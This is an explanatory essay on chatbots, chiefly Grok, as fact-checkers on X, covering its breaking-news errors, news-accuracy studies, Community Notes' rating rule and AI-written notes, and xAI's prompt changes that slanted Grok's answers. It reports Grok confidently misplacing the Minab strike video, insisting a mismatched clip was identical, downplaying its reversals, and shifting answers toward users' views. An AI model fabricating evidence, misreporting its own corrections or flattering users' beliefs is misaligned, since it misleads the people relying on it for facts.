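Chatbots answer least accurately when news is breaking. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* covers Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June 2025, at the start of the war. Grok posted about 450,000 times in English, Arabic and Spanish in that period, and a language model classed almost 130,000 of those posts as related to the conflict. Nearly half of the 130,000 were about misinformation and verification. DFRLab examined several cases closely but didn't grade all 130,000 posts, so there is no overall error rate.

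In one case, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport got more than 6.8 million views. The person who posted it said it was real and challenged people to check with Grok, but when he tagged Grok himself, it contradicted him. Other users kept asking, and Grok answered 312 times. In 31 percent of its answers before a Community Note appeared under the video, Grok said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. In another 3 percent, it accepted the damage as real but placed it at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It also said the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

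If each answer had a 34 percent chance of treating the damage as real, two people who asked separately would have had about a 45 percent chance (2 × 0.34 × 0.66) of getting conflicting answers. Each would have seen a single confident reply, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one.

The note was visible by 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok used the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though it still called the footage real in a few answers. It became more accurate because people had worked out the answer and put it where Grok could retrieve it.

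Grok was much more consistent about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. DFRLab found that in more than 170 answers, Grok consistently said it couldn't verify the claim. Grok didn't have to identify a video to assess this rumour.

### A video from Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, missiles hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. At least 160 people died, most of them children, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, and later investigations by several news organisations pointed to US missiles. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) tracked Grok's answers to people about a video from the scene.

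A user asked Grok for the exact time and place of the video. Grok answered that it showed the aftermath of a Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, on 16 December 2014, and that it matched footage from the BBC, NBC and CNN. Another user asked for proof, and Grok linked to a 2014 NBC broadcast that looked nothing like the video. When a user pointed this out, Grok replied that the two were identical, down to a silver car. It added that there had been no strike on an Iranian school.

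Grok meanwhile repeatedly told other users that the video came from Kabul, where an attack in May 2021 had killed dozens of schoolgirls. Later it correctly told some people that the footage was new and came from Minab, citing the Spanish news agency EFE. When users accused it of lying, it replied that it was "just updating on verification".

The reporter Nilo Tabrizy had posted the building's coordinates on X on 28 February, so the right answer was already available there. Grok's correction reached only those who asked late enough or came back to the thread. Anyone who had read the Peshawar answer and moved on would still have believed that a real attack was a hoax. Grok made the same kind of mistake with photographs of the victims' graves, placing them in Jakarta for some users and giving others a different explanation, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026).

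Journalists picked out these failures, and Grok also got things right during the war. ASL19 notes in its September review, *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), that Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes gave accurate answers that cited professional fact-checkers.

### Why fresh events are hard

A language model's training data contains nothing about the same day's events, so the chatbot depends on what it can retrieve. In the first hours there are few reliable pages and many rumours. While Grok was denying the Minab strike, some users on X were also claiming the strike had never happened, and RTÉ suggests such posts influenced Grok's answers. Grok told one user that it prioritises live posts on X from verified accounts or with high engagement. A chatbot's description of its own workings is poor evidence, but if this one is accurate, a popular rumour would get priority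 over a careful post that few people had seen.

Retrieval helps even less with pictures. A search can establish that missiles hit Tel Aviv, but not that a particular video shows it. DFRLab found that Grok had called an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings real, based on genuine reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. People who make fakes choose events that are in the news, so those reports would have existed whether the video was real or fake, and they were hardly evidence about it. The Minab verdict was wrong in the opposite direction. Old footage often recirculates in wartime, so "this is from 2014" is a sensible guess about an unknown clip, but Grok presented the guess as an exact match.

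Models are also weaker at reading images in general. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, from Hacks/Hackers, gives results for models from late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, the best overall, scored 83.8 percent on questions it could use search to answer and 46.1 percent on questions about images. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus had similar gaps.

Chatbots almost always answer, whereas a journalist who hasn't yet identified where a video comes from can wait. Researchers at OpenAI attribute this to how developers train and test models. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20 percent chance of being right should still guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 percent. Most tests have not penalised wrong answers,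 so training has favoured models that guess.

### Asking again after the fact-check

Since February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact has been asking chatbots about claims just before it publishes its own articles on those claims, and again afterwards. Its reporters write a neutral question and send it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. Of the 33 errors before publication, 23 involved Grok and 27 concerned images or video.

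One of these videos showed a fire near Glasgow's main station in March. A post on X claimed it showed Tel Aviv after an Iranian attack, and Grok agreed. ChatGPT and a Gemini model identified the video as older footage from October 2024, and ChatGPT named a street in Tel Aviv. On X, Grok had also described it as a fire in Tel Aviv in 2024, so a user who checked with a second chatbot might have got the same wrong answer. According to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026), Grok also said that a genuine photograph of the fire was AI-generated, before saying that it had misidentified the video.

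Chatbots often corrected their mistakes after a fact-check was published. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real did so. But two Gemini models still said that a fake image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, was real. Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said that he wasn't the mayor.

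Full Fact doesn't say how many answers it collected, so 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. The companies also objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to posts rather than the images themselves. This matters because a model that can't open a link has to guess what the picture shows. Google complained that the Gemini models were out of date and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when published fact-checks were available to retrieve, so the retest can't show what Gemini would have told a user on the first day.

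### Questions about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a large international study of how chatbots answer ordinary news questions. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters' journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

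Significant problems appeared in 45 percent of the answers, though not all of those answers were false. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31 percent of answers and included missing links and links that didn't support the claim. Significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation, affected 20 percent. Some of these were mistakes about who held an office. Three of the chatbots named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, including Copilot, which gave the date he died in the same answer.

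The share of answers with a significant problem other than sourcing varied widely by question. It was 47 percent for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake and 9 percent for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters had added.

The broadcasters are not neutral judges, because they compete with chatbots for readers and used the results to call for regulation. They also had no human-written answers for comparison. They asked the chatbots to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and this probably caused some of the sourcing problems. Ordinary users rarely make such requests. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51 to 37 percent since its first study six months earlier, but the share with accuracy problems had fallen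 only from 31 to 25 percent. The broadcasters do not seem to have repeated the study in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still gives the 2025 figures.

Newer models do much better on a narrower test. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC stories in six languages over two weeks in February 2026. They asked six chatbots with web search these questions, usually within a day of the story's publication. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 percent right, Grok 4 got 95.0 percent and GPT-5 got 85.0 percent.

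Multiple choice makes the task easier. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87 to about 70 percent. Accuracy was also lower in Hindi, at 79 percent, than in the other five languages, which ranged from 89 to 91 percent. Chatbots answering in Hindi often relied on English pages that gave different details.

Grok's 95 percent here is consistent with its failures on Minab, because there was much less for it to find in the first hours after Minab. Each question here came from a published BBC story, so reporters had already established the answer and the chatbot had to find it. More than 70 percent of the errors came from retrieving the wrong page or nothing useful, and when a chatbot found the right source, it nearly always gave the right answer.

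Chatbots also struggle to judge political claims. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They struggled even with reasoning and web search, but did better when the researchers gave them selected evidence. The test was strict, because a model could recognise a claim as false and still choose the wrong label for how false it was.

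Without searching, the best current models can correctly answer many questions about facts that don't change from day to day. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a set of difficult specialist questions, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 percent correctly. It scores 67 on an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so it gets roughly 12 percent wrong and leaves most of the rest unanswered. Everyday disputes usually involve much easier questions.

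### Why disputes are harder than ordinary questions

Even a perfect measurement of a chatbot's accuracy on ordinary questions would probably overstate how often it is right in disputes. People rarely need an arbiter for settled facts such as the capital of France. They are more likely to want one when sources conflict, the news is recent or the wording is ambiguous, which is also when chatbots make mistakes.

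Suppose 90 percent of factual questions are easy and a chatbot gets 98 percent of them right, while it gets 70 percent of the hard ones right. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.70 ≈ 0.95.

Now suppose people disagree about 5 percent of the easy questions and half of the hard ones. Disputes then consist of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 easy questions for every 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 hard ones, so 53 percent of disputes are about hard questions. Accuracy in disputes is

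0.47 × 0.98 + 0.53 × 0.70 ≈ 0.83.

The chatbot hasn't changed, but its error rate is about 17 percent in disputes and 5 percent overall.

The numbers are invented, but the requests on X do lean towards difficult subjects. Just over half of the questioned posts that Wack and Warren could assign to a topic were about war, geopolitics, politics or government. The broadcasters' results also depended heavily on the question, with five times as many problems on the earthquake as on the World Cup.

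The effect depends on whether the things that make people disagree also mislead the chatbot. Ana and Ben disagreed about Rome because of New York's winters, but a chatbot can easily compare the two cities' latitudes, which are in any atlas. Grok judged about half of the questioned posts on X to be true, and some were probably easy to confirm. Selective press coverage also makes Grok look less accurate than it is, because journalists write about it when it makes a striking mistake. Mantzarlis warns about breaking news but thinks research shows that Grok's verdicts may be "more right than wrong at scale".

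Disputes are also harder for chatbots because one of the people asking usually believes something false. Ben might ask, "How much further north is New York than Rome?" when Rome is actually further north. Suzgun and colleagues tested questions like this by slightly altering the facts in real news stories. Chatbots that answered 88 to 96 percent of the normal questions correctly got only 19 to 70 percent of the altered ones right, and the most easily misled chatbot accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time.

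## Notes that people on opposing sides must approve

When Ana tags Grok under Ben's post, a single chatbot decides the answer, and few people besides Ana are likely to see it. X's older system for doubtful posts, Community Notes, began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short corrections, usually with links to sources, and other volunteers rate them. According to X, a note appears publicly on a post if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful, and the company's own teams can't edit it. Ben may still reject such a note, but he can't easily say that only his opponents believe it.

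### How the rating rule works

Birdwatch originally recommended a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were "helpful". A large group with the same politics could reach that share on its own. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described a replacement that separates a note's general appeal from its appeal to one side. With 1 for a helpful rating and 0 for an unhelpful one, the software predicts each rating as

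average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

The software sets these numbers together so that the predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible. It infers viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without data on who is on the left or the right, and in practice these viewpoints correspond closely to politics. The last term accounts for people who like a note because it suits their side. Only the note's score counts towards displaying it.

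Suppose the average is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (so leniency is 0), and the viewpoint is −1 for people on the left and +1 for people on the right. Two notes each get 20 ratings.

| | Helpful, left | Helpful, right | Helpful, overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 17 of 17 | 0 of 3 | 85% | 0.2 |
| Note with support from both sides | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.5 |

For the one-sided note, the predictions fit if

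- left: 0.3 + score − slant = 1
- right: 0.3 + score + slant = 0

which gives a score of 0.2 and a slant of −0.5. For the other note, both sides average 0.8, so the slant is 0 and the score is 0.5. The threshold for display is about 0.4. The old rule would have picked the one-sided note, while the new rule picks the one with support from both sides.

The real calculation also pulls every score towards zero, and a note needs a good number of ratings to overcome this. A note effectively needs about ten ratings to appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own Community Notes team. Ben's post about latitude would probably get too little attention for that. Roughly 90 percent of all notes never appear, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may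 not survive AI*.

### Helpful is not the same as true

Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues, who found that 97 percent of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But the rule measures agreement, and it protects best against errors that people disagree about along political lines. Plenty of people on both sides believe that old window glass has flowed downwards, so a note repeating that myth could win their approval. An accurate note can also fail to win approval because one side dislikes it.

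Contributors have another reason to go along with others. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that since September 2022, new contributors have had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the notes' eventual outcomes. Writers lose that right if raters reject at least three of their five latest notes. Someone who thinks a note is correct but expects it to fail therefore has an incentive to rate it unhelpful.

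### When a language model writes the note

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes. X labels these notes as AI-generated, and human contributors rate them like any others. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker tested one such program for three months from November 2025. A Grok model gathered evidence from the web and X, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on posts from the same set, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

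On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all marked a larger share of the model's notes as helpful. The advantage was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among raters on the left and in the centre, but only 0.01 among those on the right, after adjusting for differences between individual notes and raters. Because display depends on agreement between the sides, the near-equality on the right matters more than the large advantage elsewhere.

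Thirteen percent of the model's notes appeared, compared with 18 percent of human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this partly to timing, because the program had access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, and late notes collect fewer ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the model's notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. The difference in how many notes would then have qualified for display could have been due to chance.

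The reasons raters can give for their ratings suggest why they liked the model's notes. They credited the model's notes with good sources more often than notes written by people (58 percent compared with 51) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15 percent compared with 22). But raters who had reservations about a note were about equally likely to call it incorrect whether a person or the model had written it, so the test doesn't show that the model's notes are more accurate.

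The model's main weakness was correcting posts that needed no correction, often because it had taken a joke literally. Among raters with reservations, 37 percent called its notes unnecessary, compared with 26 percent for human notes. Its notes also had little or no advantage over human notes on posts about AI-generated content.

Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible Community Notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026 (*8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*). In June, X's own AI program, which uses two Grok models, wrote 52 percent by itself, according to Miller and colleagues. They also report that, a year after AI writers joined, the number of notes displayed each day had risen by 86 percent.

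X trained one of the two models on what raters had previously found helpful. This teaches the model to write notes that people will approve, which is useful only to the extent that people approve accurate notes. Some notes must also pass separate checks against screenshots of their sources.

### Speed and coverage

Reaching agreement takes time. In the spring of 2025, Bobek and colleagues found that the first helpful note appeared a median of 21 hours after the post. Of the posts that eventually got a helpful note, 85.7 percent had someone tag Grok before it appeared. That figure includes requests of every kind, even jokes, so it doesn't show that those readers had a correct answer earlier. It is also probably too high for noted posts in general, because the sample contains only posts on which somebody tagged Grok. It leaves out posts that got a note so quickly that nobody bothered to ask.

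Wack and Warren found a similar order in early 2026. Of 968 posts with both a request to Grok and a displayed note, only 55 were already showing the note when Grok was first asked. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request, while Grok usually answered within about a minute.

Most of the delay seems to come from rating notes rather than writing them. When a questioned post had any notes, the first note came before the first request to Grok in 45.5 percent of cases, so contributors and people tagging Grok were reacting at about the same time. Writing notes faster may therefore help less than expected. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that notes took almost equally long to reach a verdict whoever wrote them, with a median of 6.0 hours for AI and 6.3 hours for people.

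Displayed notes are also rare. Contributors wrote at least one note on 15.6 percent of the 29,294 questioned posts that Wack and Warren studied, but X displayed one on only 3.3 percent. Many of the questioned posts were true and needed no correction, so that figure understates the coverage of false posts. Even among posts that Grok judged false, however, only 7.0 percent had a displayed note, compared with 1.6 percent of those it judged true.

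### No notes for true posts

Suppose Ana posts that Rome is further north than New York, and hundreds of readers doubt it. A contributor can write a note that gives both latitudes and confirms the post, but X won't display it even if raters on both sides call it helpful. Wack and Warren examined the program's public code and found that X displays only notes that label a post as misleading.

Going by Grok's clear verdicts, 51.4 percent of the posts that people questioned were true. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming questioned posts, and none appeared. Raters marked these notes helpful 60.6 percent of the time, compared with 50.0 percent for notes that called a questioned post misleading.

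X stopped giving confirming notes any status in March 2022, explaining that raters often said the post didn't need a note. It started giving them a status again later that year but still didn't let them qualify for display. Wack and Warren's figures cast doubt on X's explanation. In 2022, raters gave that reason in 11.2 percent of their unfavourable ratings of confirming notes, compared with 49.4 percent for notes that called a post misleading. X says in its guide that it plans to make confirming notes eligible for display.

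Until a note is approved, a doubtful reader sees no note on a false post, just as on a true one. By Grok's verdicts, 98.4 percent of true posts and 93.0 percent of false ones had no displayed note. The absence of a note is therefore very weak evidence that a questioned post is true. It multiplies the odds by 0.984/0.930, or about 1.06, which raises the probability from 51.4 percent to about 53 percent.

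Professional fact-checkers also rarely confirm that a claim is true, because they mostly choose claims that look false. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8 percent of the verdicts from 39 organisations were "true". The exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions and found 73.7 percent of the claims it checked to be true. Grok also answers whatever people ask, and it is the only one of X's two systems that can publicly confirm to a doubter that a post is right.

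There is a reasonable case for caution about displaying confirmations. An accurate post can still mislead by omission, and a note confirming it would make it more persuasive. Confirming notes would also take up the time of volunteers, who already can't rate everything. Wack and Warren recommend testing whether such notes help people believe accurate claims without making them trust misleading ones.

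The 51.4 percent rests on Grok's own verdicts, which professional fact-checkers often disagree with. If Grok makes mistakes equally often in both directions, the figure hardly changes, because it is so close to half. With a 20 percent error rate on true and false posts alike, the real share of true posts would be about 52 percent. Lopsided errors would matter much more. Suppose Grok calls 30 percent of false posts true but only 10 percent of true posts false. The real share *t* then satisfies

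0.9*t* + 0.3(1 − *t*) = 0.514, which gives *t* ≈ 0.36.

Errors like these are plausible, since Grok has accepted many posts that Community Notes labeled misleading. Wack and Warren got 50.2 percent when they used Perplexity's judgments as the reference, but Perplexity could make some of the same mistakes as Grok. The sample also leaves out posts that were gone by August 2026, and people may be more likely to delete false posts than true ones. The actual share of true posts could therefore be well below half, but even 36 percent would mean many people who ask are doubting something true.

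### Did Grok draw people away from writing notes?

Someone who can get an answer from Grok in a minute has less reason to write a note and wait for strangers to rate it. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou tested whether Grok's arrival reduced participation. They used data from the three months before the launch to project participation without Grok. In the three months after the launch, note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all declined by statistically significant amounts.

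Three months is a short period for such a projection, and anything else that changed around March 2025 would look like an effect of Grok. The United States changed presidents during the earlier months, and a quieter spring alone could have led to fewer notes. Volunteers may also have been getting tired. Indicator's report on the future of the programme cites signs of fatigue in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). A trend line can account for a steady decline, but not for one that was already accelerating.

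Renault and colleagues also found that the number of proposed notes fell substantially after Grok arrived. They suspect that people use chatbots instead of notes, but say their paper provides no evidence of what caused the fall.

Bobek and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the two systems run largely in parallel. After adjusting for a post's topic, popularity and other features, they found no significant association between the number of requests to Grok under it and whether it attracted a request for a note or got a helpful one. But they compared posts with one another after Grok had arrived. If Grok made contributors lose interest in the whole programme and cut the number of notes by a fifth on every post, posts with many requests to Grok would lose no more than the rest, and the comparison would not show the decline. Both findings can therefore be correct. Grok may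 well have reduced participation, but a before-and-after comparison without a control group is weak evidence that it did.

The systems have also become less separate since then. Miller and colleagues report that questions such as "@grok is this true?" now help determine which posts AI programs consider for notes, so a request to Grok can indirectly lead to a note. In February 2026, X also introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and contributors rate and help revise, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

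Mistakes can also pass between the systems. In October 2025 a proposed note claimed that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The video was new, and the note never got the approval it needed to appear on the post, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). That's Nonsense reports that Grok also cited the proposed note and told users that the video was old.

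## When the owner changes the arbiter

X says its own teams can't edit a Community Note. But Grok's maker, xAI, which Elon Musk controls, can change what Grok tells everybody by rewriting a few lines of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software puts before every conversation. In early 2026, X users asked Grok whether something was true about 8,100 times a day. A new line that altered one verdict in twenty would alter about 400 a day.

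According to PolitiFact, X users found in February 2025 that someone had changed Grok so that it wouldn't name Musk when asked who spreads misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change.

xAI gave the same explanation in May, when Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated threads. DW's *How trustworthy are AI fact checks?* (2025) shows one user asking about HBO and getting an answer about South Africa. President Trump had claimed that white South Africans were facing a genocide, for which there is no proof. xAI said that someone, whom it didn't name, had altered the prompt in the early hours of 14 May to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. It promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking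 about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

People noticed this change because the subject appeared in Grok's replies in unrelated threads. If the change had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

The July changes were official. In June, a user complained that Grok had said right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly". Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. On 4 July, he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok soon told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune.

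By 8 July Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that on 11 July xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On 15 July, about a week after withdrawing the instruction, xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

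### What outsiders can see

xAI publishes its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and which keeps a dated record of every published change. Reporters found the new lines about the media there within days. When Grok turned antisemitic, the independent researcher Simon Willison guessed that those lines were the cause.

xAI then ran its own tests and blamed different lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Willison pointed out that the first of these had never appeared in the published prompts. If xAI's account is right, anyone who relied on the public record would have blamed the wrong text.

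An owner can also change where a chatbot looks for answers. Grok 4, which xAI released that same week, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. The app showed users these searches. When one user asked which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, Grok reviewed Musk's posts before answering, according to Space Daily. In tests by the news agency AFP, Grok referred to Musk on some questions but not most.

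xAI's explanation was that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and had then looked for the views of its company or Musk. The company added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If that explanation is correct, Musk's views influenced the answers without anyone having ordered it. Changes to the way a search tool ranks its results would be harder to detect, because the user sees only the pages it returns.

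Further training changes the numbers inside the model, which leaves no readable trace. The political scientist Joan Timoneda notes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) that developers disclose only part of how they shape answers. An outsider usually can't tell whether a change came from training, the prompt or a filter that alters replies before users see them. The only evidence may be a difference between new answers and old ones that somebody saved.

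The same is true when a company corrects a single answer. A user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it replied "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the new answer was "low fertility rates", one of his regular concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Someone who first asked the next day would have had no reason to suspect a change. Arguing with a chatbot in public is a much weaker way to change its answer. In March 2026, X's head of product told Grok in a thread to revise a wrong verdict, but Grok repeated the verdict.

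### The same 41 questions under different prompts

The New York Times measured the effect of the 2025 prompts by asking Grok, through the API, 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Its reporters repeated the questions with the different system prompts xAI had used over time, which separates the effect of the instructions from that of later training.

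By 11 July, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, mostly those about government or the economy. About a third of the answers, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left, according to a passage from the article quoted by FlowingData (2025). The Decoder says only that Grok "still leaned left" on social issues and doesn't mention the shift to the left.

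These counts are weak evidence of an overall move to the right. Suppose 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left. If each had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten. Counting directions also ignores how far each answer moved. The instructions and some individual answers are better evidence that xAI was pushing Grok to the right.

One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". Under the prompt of 6 July, it said the data associated the left with more violent incidents. This answer and its earlier statement that right-wing violence is more deadly could both be true, because one side could commit more attacks and the other kill more people. An instruction can therefore reverse a verdict by changing what the chatbot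 counts, even if every number it gives is correct.

The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which suggests that the public bot's slant came mostly from the prompt. But reporters can replay only the prompts they have. If they relied on the published ones, they would have missed the unpublished lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts.

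### Changes documented in 2026

Timoneda compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. Scripted users revealed their views on abortion over seven messages, asked whether it should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Each release had 50 conversations with each of five kinds of user, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model scored every answer that took a position, from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

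Grok 3 seldom took a position until pressed twice, and then it agreed with users on both sides. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still moved towards the views of conservative users, with answers averaging 3.6 for moderate conservatives and 0.8 for strong ones, but its answers to liberals averaged between 3.9 and 4.7.

If refusals count as a neutral 5, the overall averages for the two releases are 5.10 and 4.72, which look almost the same. Grok 4.3 refused about 85 percent of the time, so even a 2.5-point shift in the remaining answers changes the average by less than 0.4. A test that reported only the average could miss that shift.

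Timoneda can't say whether xAI intended the change, and nobody can repeat the February half of the comparison because Grok 3 is no longer available. Whether abortion should be legal is also not a question of fact. Grok 4.3 did worse than its rivals on a question that is factual, the cause of climate change. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, it averaged 9.6 when the user expressed no view and 6.8 when the user was strongly sceptical. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral all stayed above 9.8 with the same sceptics. Grok's answers moved towards the sceptics' view, but there is no earlier result to compare this with, so it doesn't show that xAI caused the shift.

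In another test, on 21 October 2026, the research group Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol which candidate to vote for in each of 479 American races, three times per race. It used the API with web search on and told the models not to hedge. Among answers that named a major-party candidate, Grok chose the Republican 92 percent of the time and GPT chose the Democrat 97 percent of the time, according to Lin's *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

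The consumer apps refused the same question, so these figures don't describe what most voters would see. When Convovo switched search off and listed the candidates, Grok also refused on all three tries in 441 races. Because Convovo changed both things at once, the test can't show whether Grok's choices came from the pages it found. Results from a single point in time also can't show that an owner changed either model's answers.

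### Grokipedia as a source for other chatbots

Musk's company can also influence chatbots it doesn't own. In October 2025 it launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia that Grok writes and other chatbots cite. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) gives a count from March 2026 of about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many.

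A chatbot that cites both Wikipedia and Grokipedia may be relying on the same text twice. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) describes an earlier review in which Taha Yasseri found 1,800 Grokipedia articles to be highly derivative of Wikipedia, but with a preference for "fluency and narrative over attribution". A reader who follows a chatbot's link to Grokipedia may therefore find it harder to trace a claim further.

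Grokipedia changes the political tone of some articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's. For each sentence, a classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's "lean" was the first probability minus the second, averaged over its sentences. In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of Democrats. The average shift for Democrats was almost zero.

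The politicians' own ideology explains much of this difference. Using a left–right score based on votes in Congress, Koch and Posztos found that articles leaned further right the more conservative the politician was, and that this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Biographies of very liberal politicians shifted left from Wikipedia to Grokipedia, and those of very conservative politicians shifted right. Grokipedia may be describing each politician in the language of their supporters.

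However, the classifier can't fully separate describing a position from endorsing it. It rated Grokipedia's sentence calling Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, "a longstanding pro-life advocate" as almost certainly written by a conservative. DeWine signed a strict abortion law, so the description may be accurate, but "pro-life" is the term that opponents of abortion prefer.

Mistakes in Grokipedia have also become harder to fix. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported that by early 2026 Grok was both suggesting and approving most of the edits. DiResta and Robertson then found no sign that any article had changed between 24 April and their report in August. More than 13,000 suggestions were waiting for review, including requests to add SpaceX's June stock market listing. The public log now showed some previously accepted edits as rejected, although their text was still in the articles.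 Other chatbots can repeat an outdated page without detecting that nobody is maintaining it.

### Is this different from having an editor?

Every arbiter has an editor, as the McWhirters decided what went into the Guinness book and newspaper owners influence what their papers print. Musk's control of Grok isn't objectionable just because somebody has to choose its instructions. But xAI can change Grok's answers for everyone at once, and the replies under posts include no notice that the instructions are new. Guinness couldn't rewrite every copy in every pub overnight, and a Wikipedia reader can look up who changed a sentence and when.

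Defenders of published prompts can fairly say that few newspapers show readers what editors tell reporters. *Don't Change My View* (2025) shows that Grok 4's published prompt lets the model ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Publishing prompts helps outsiders ask better questions, as it did in July 2025. It would help more if xAI published every line and updated the public copy automatically, as Willison recommended.

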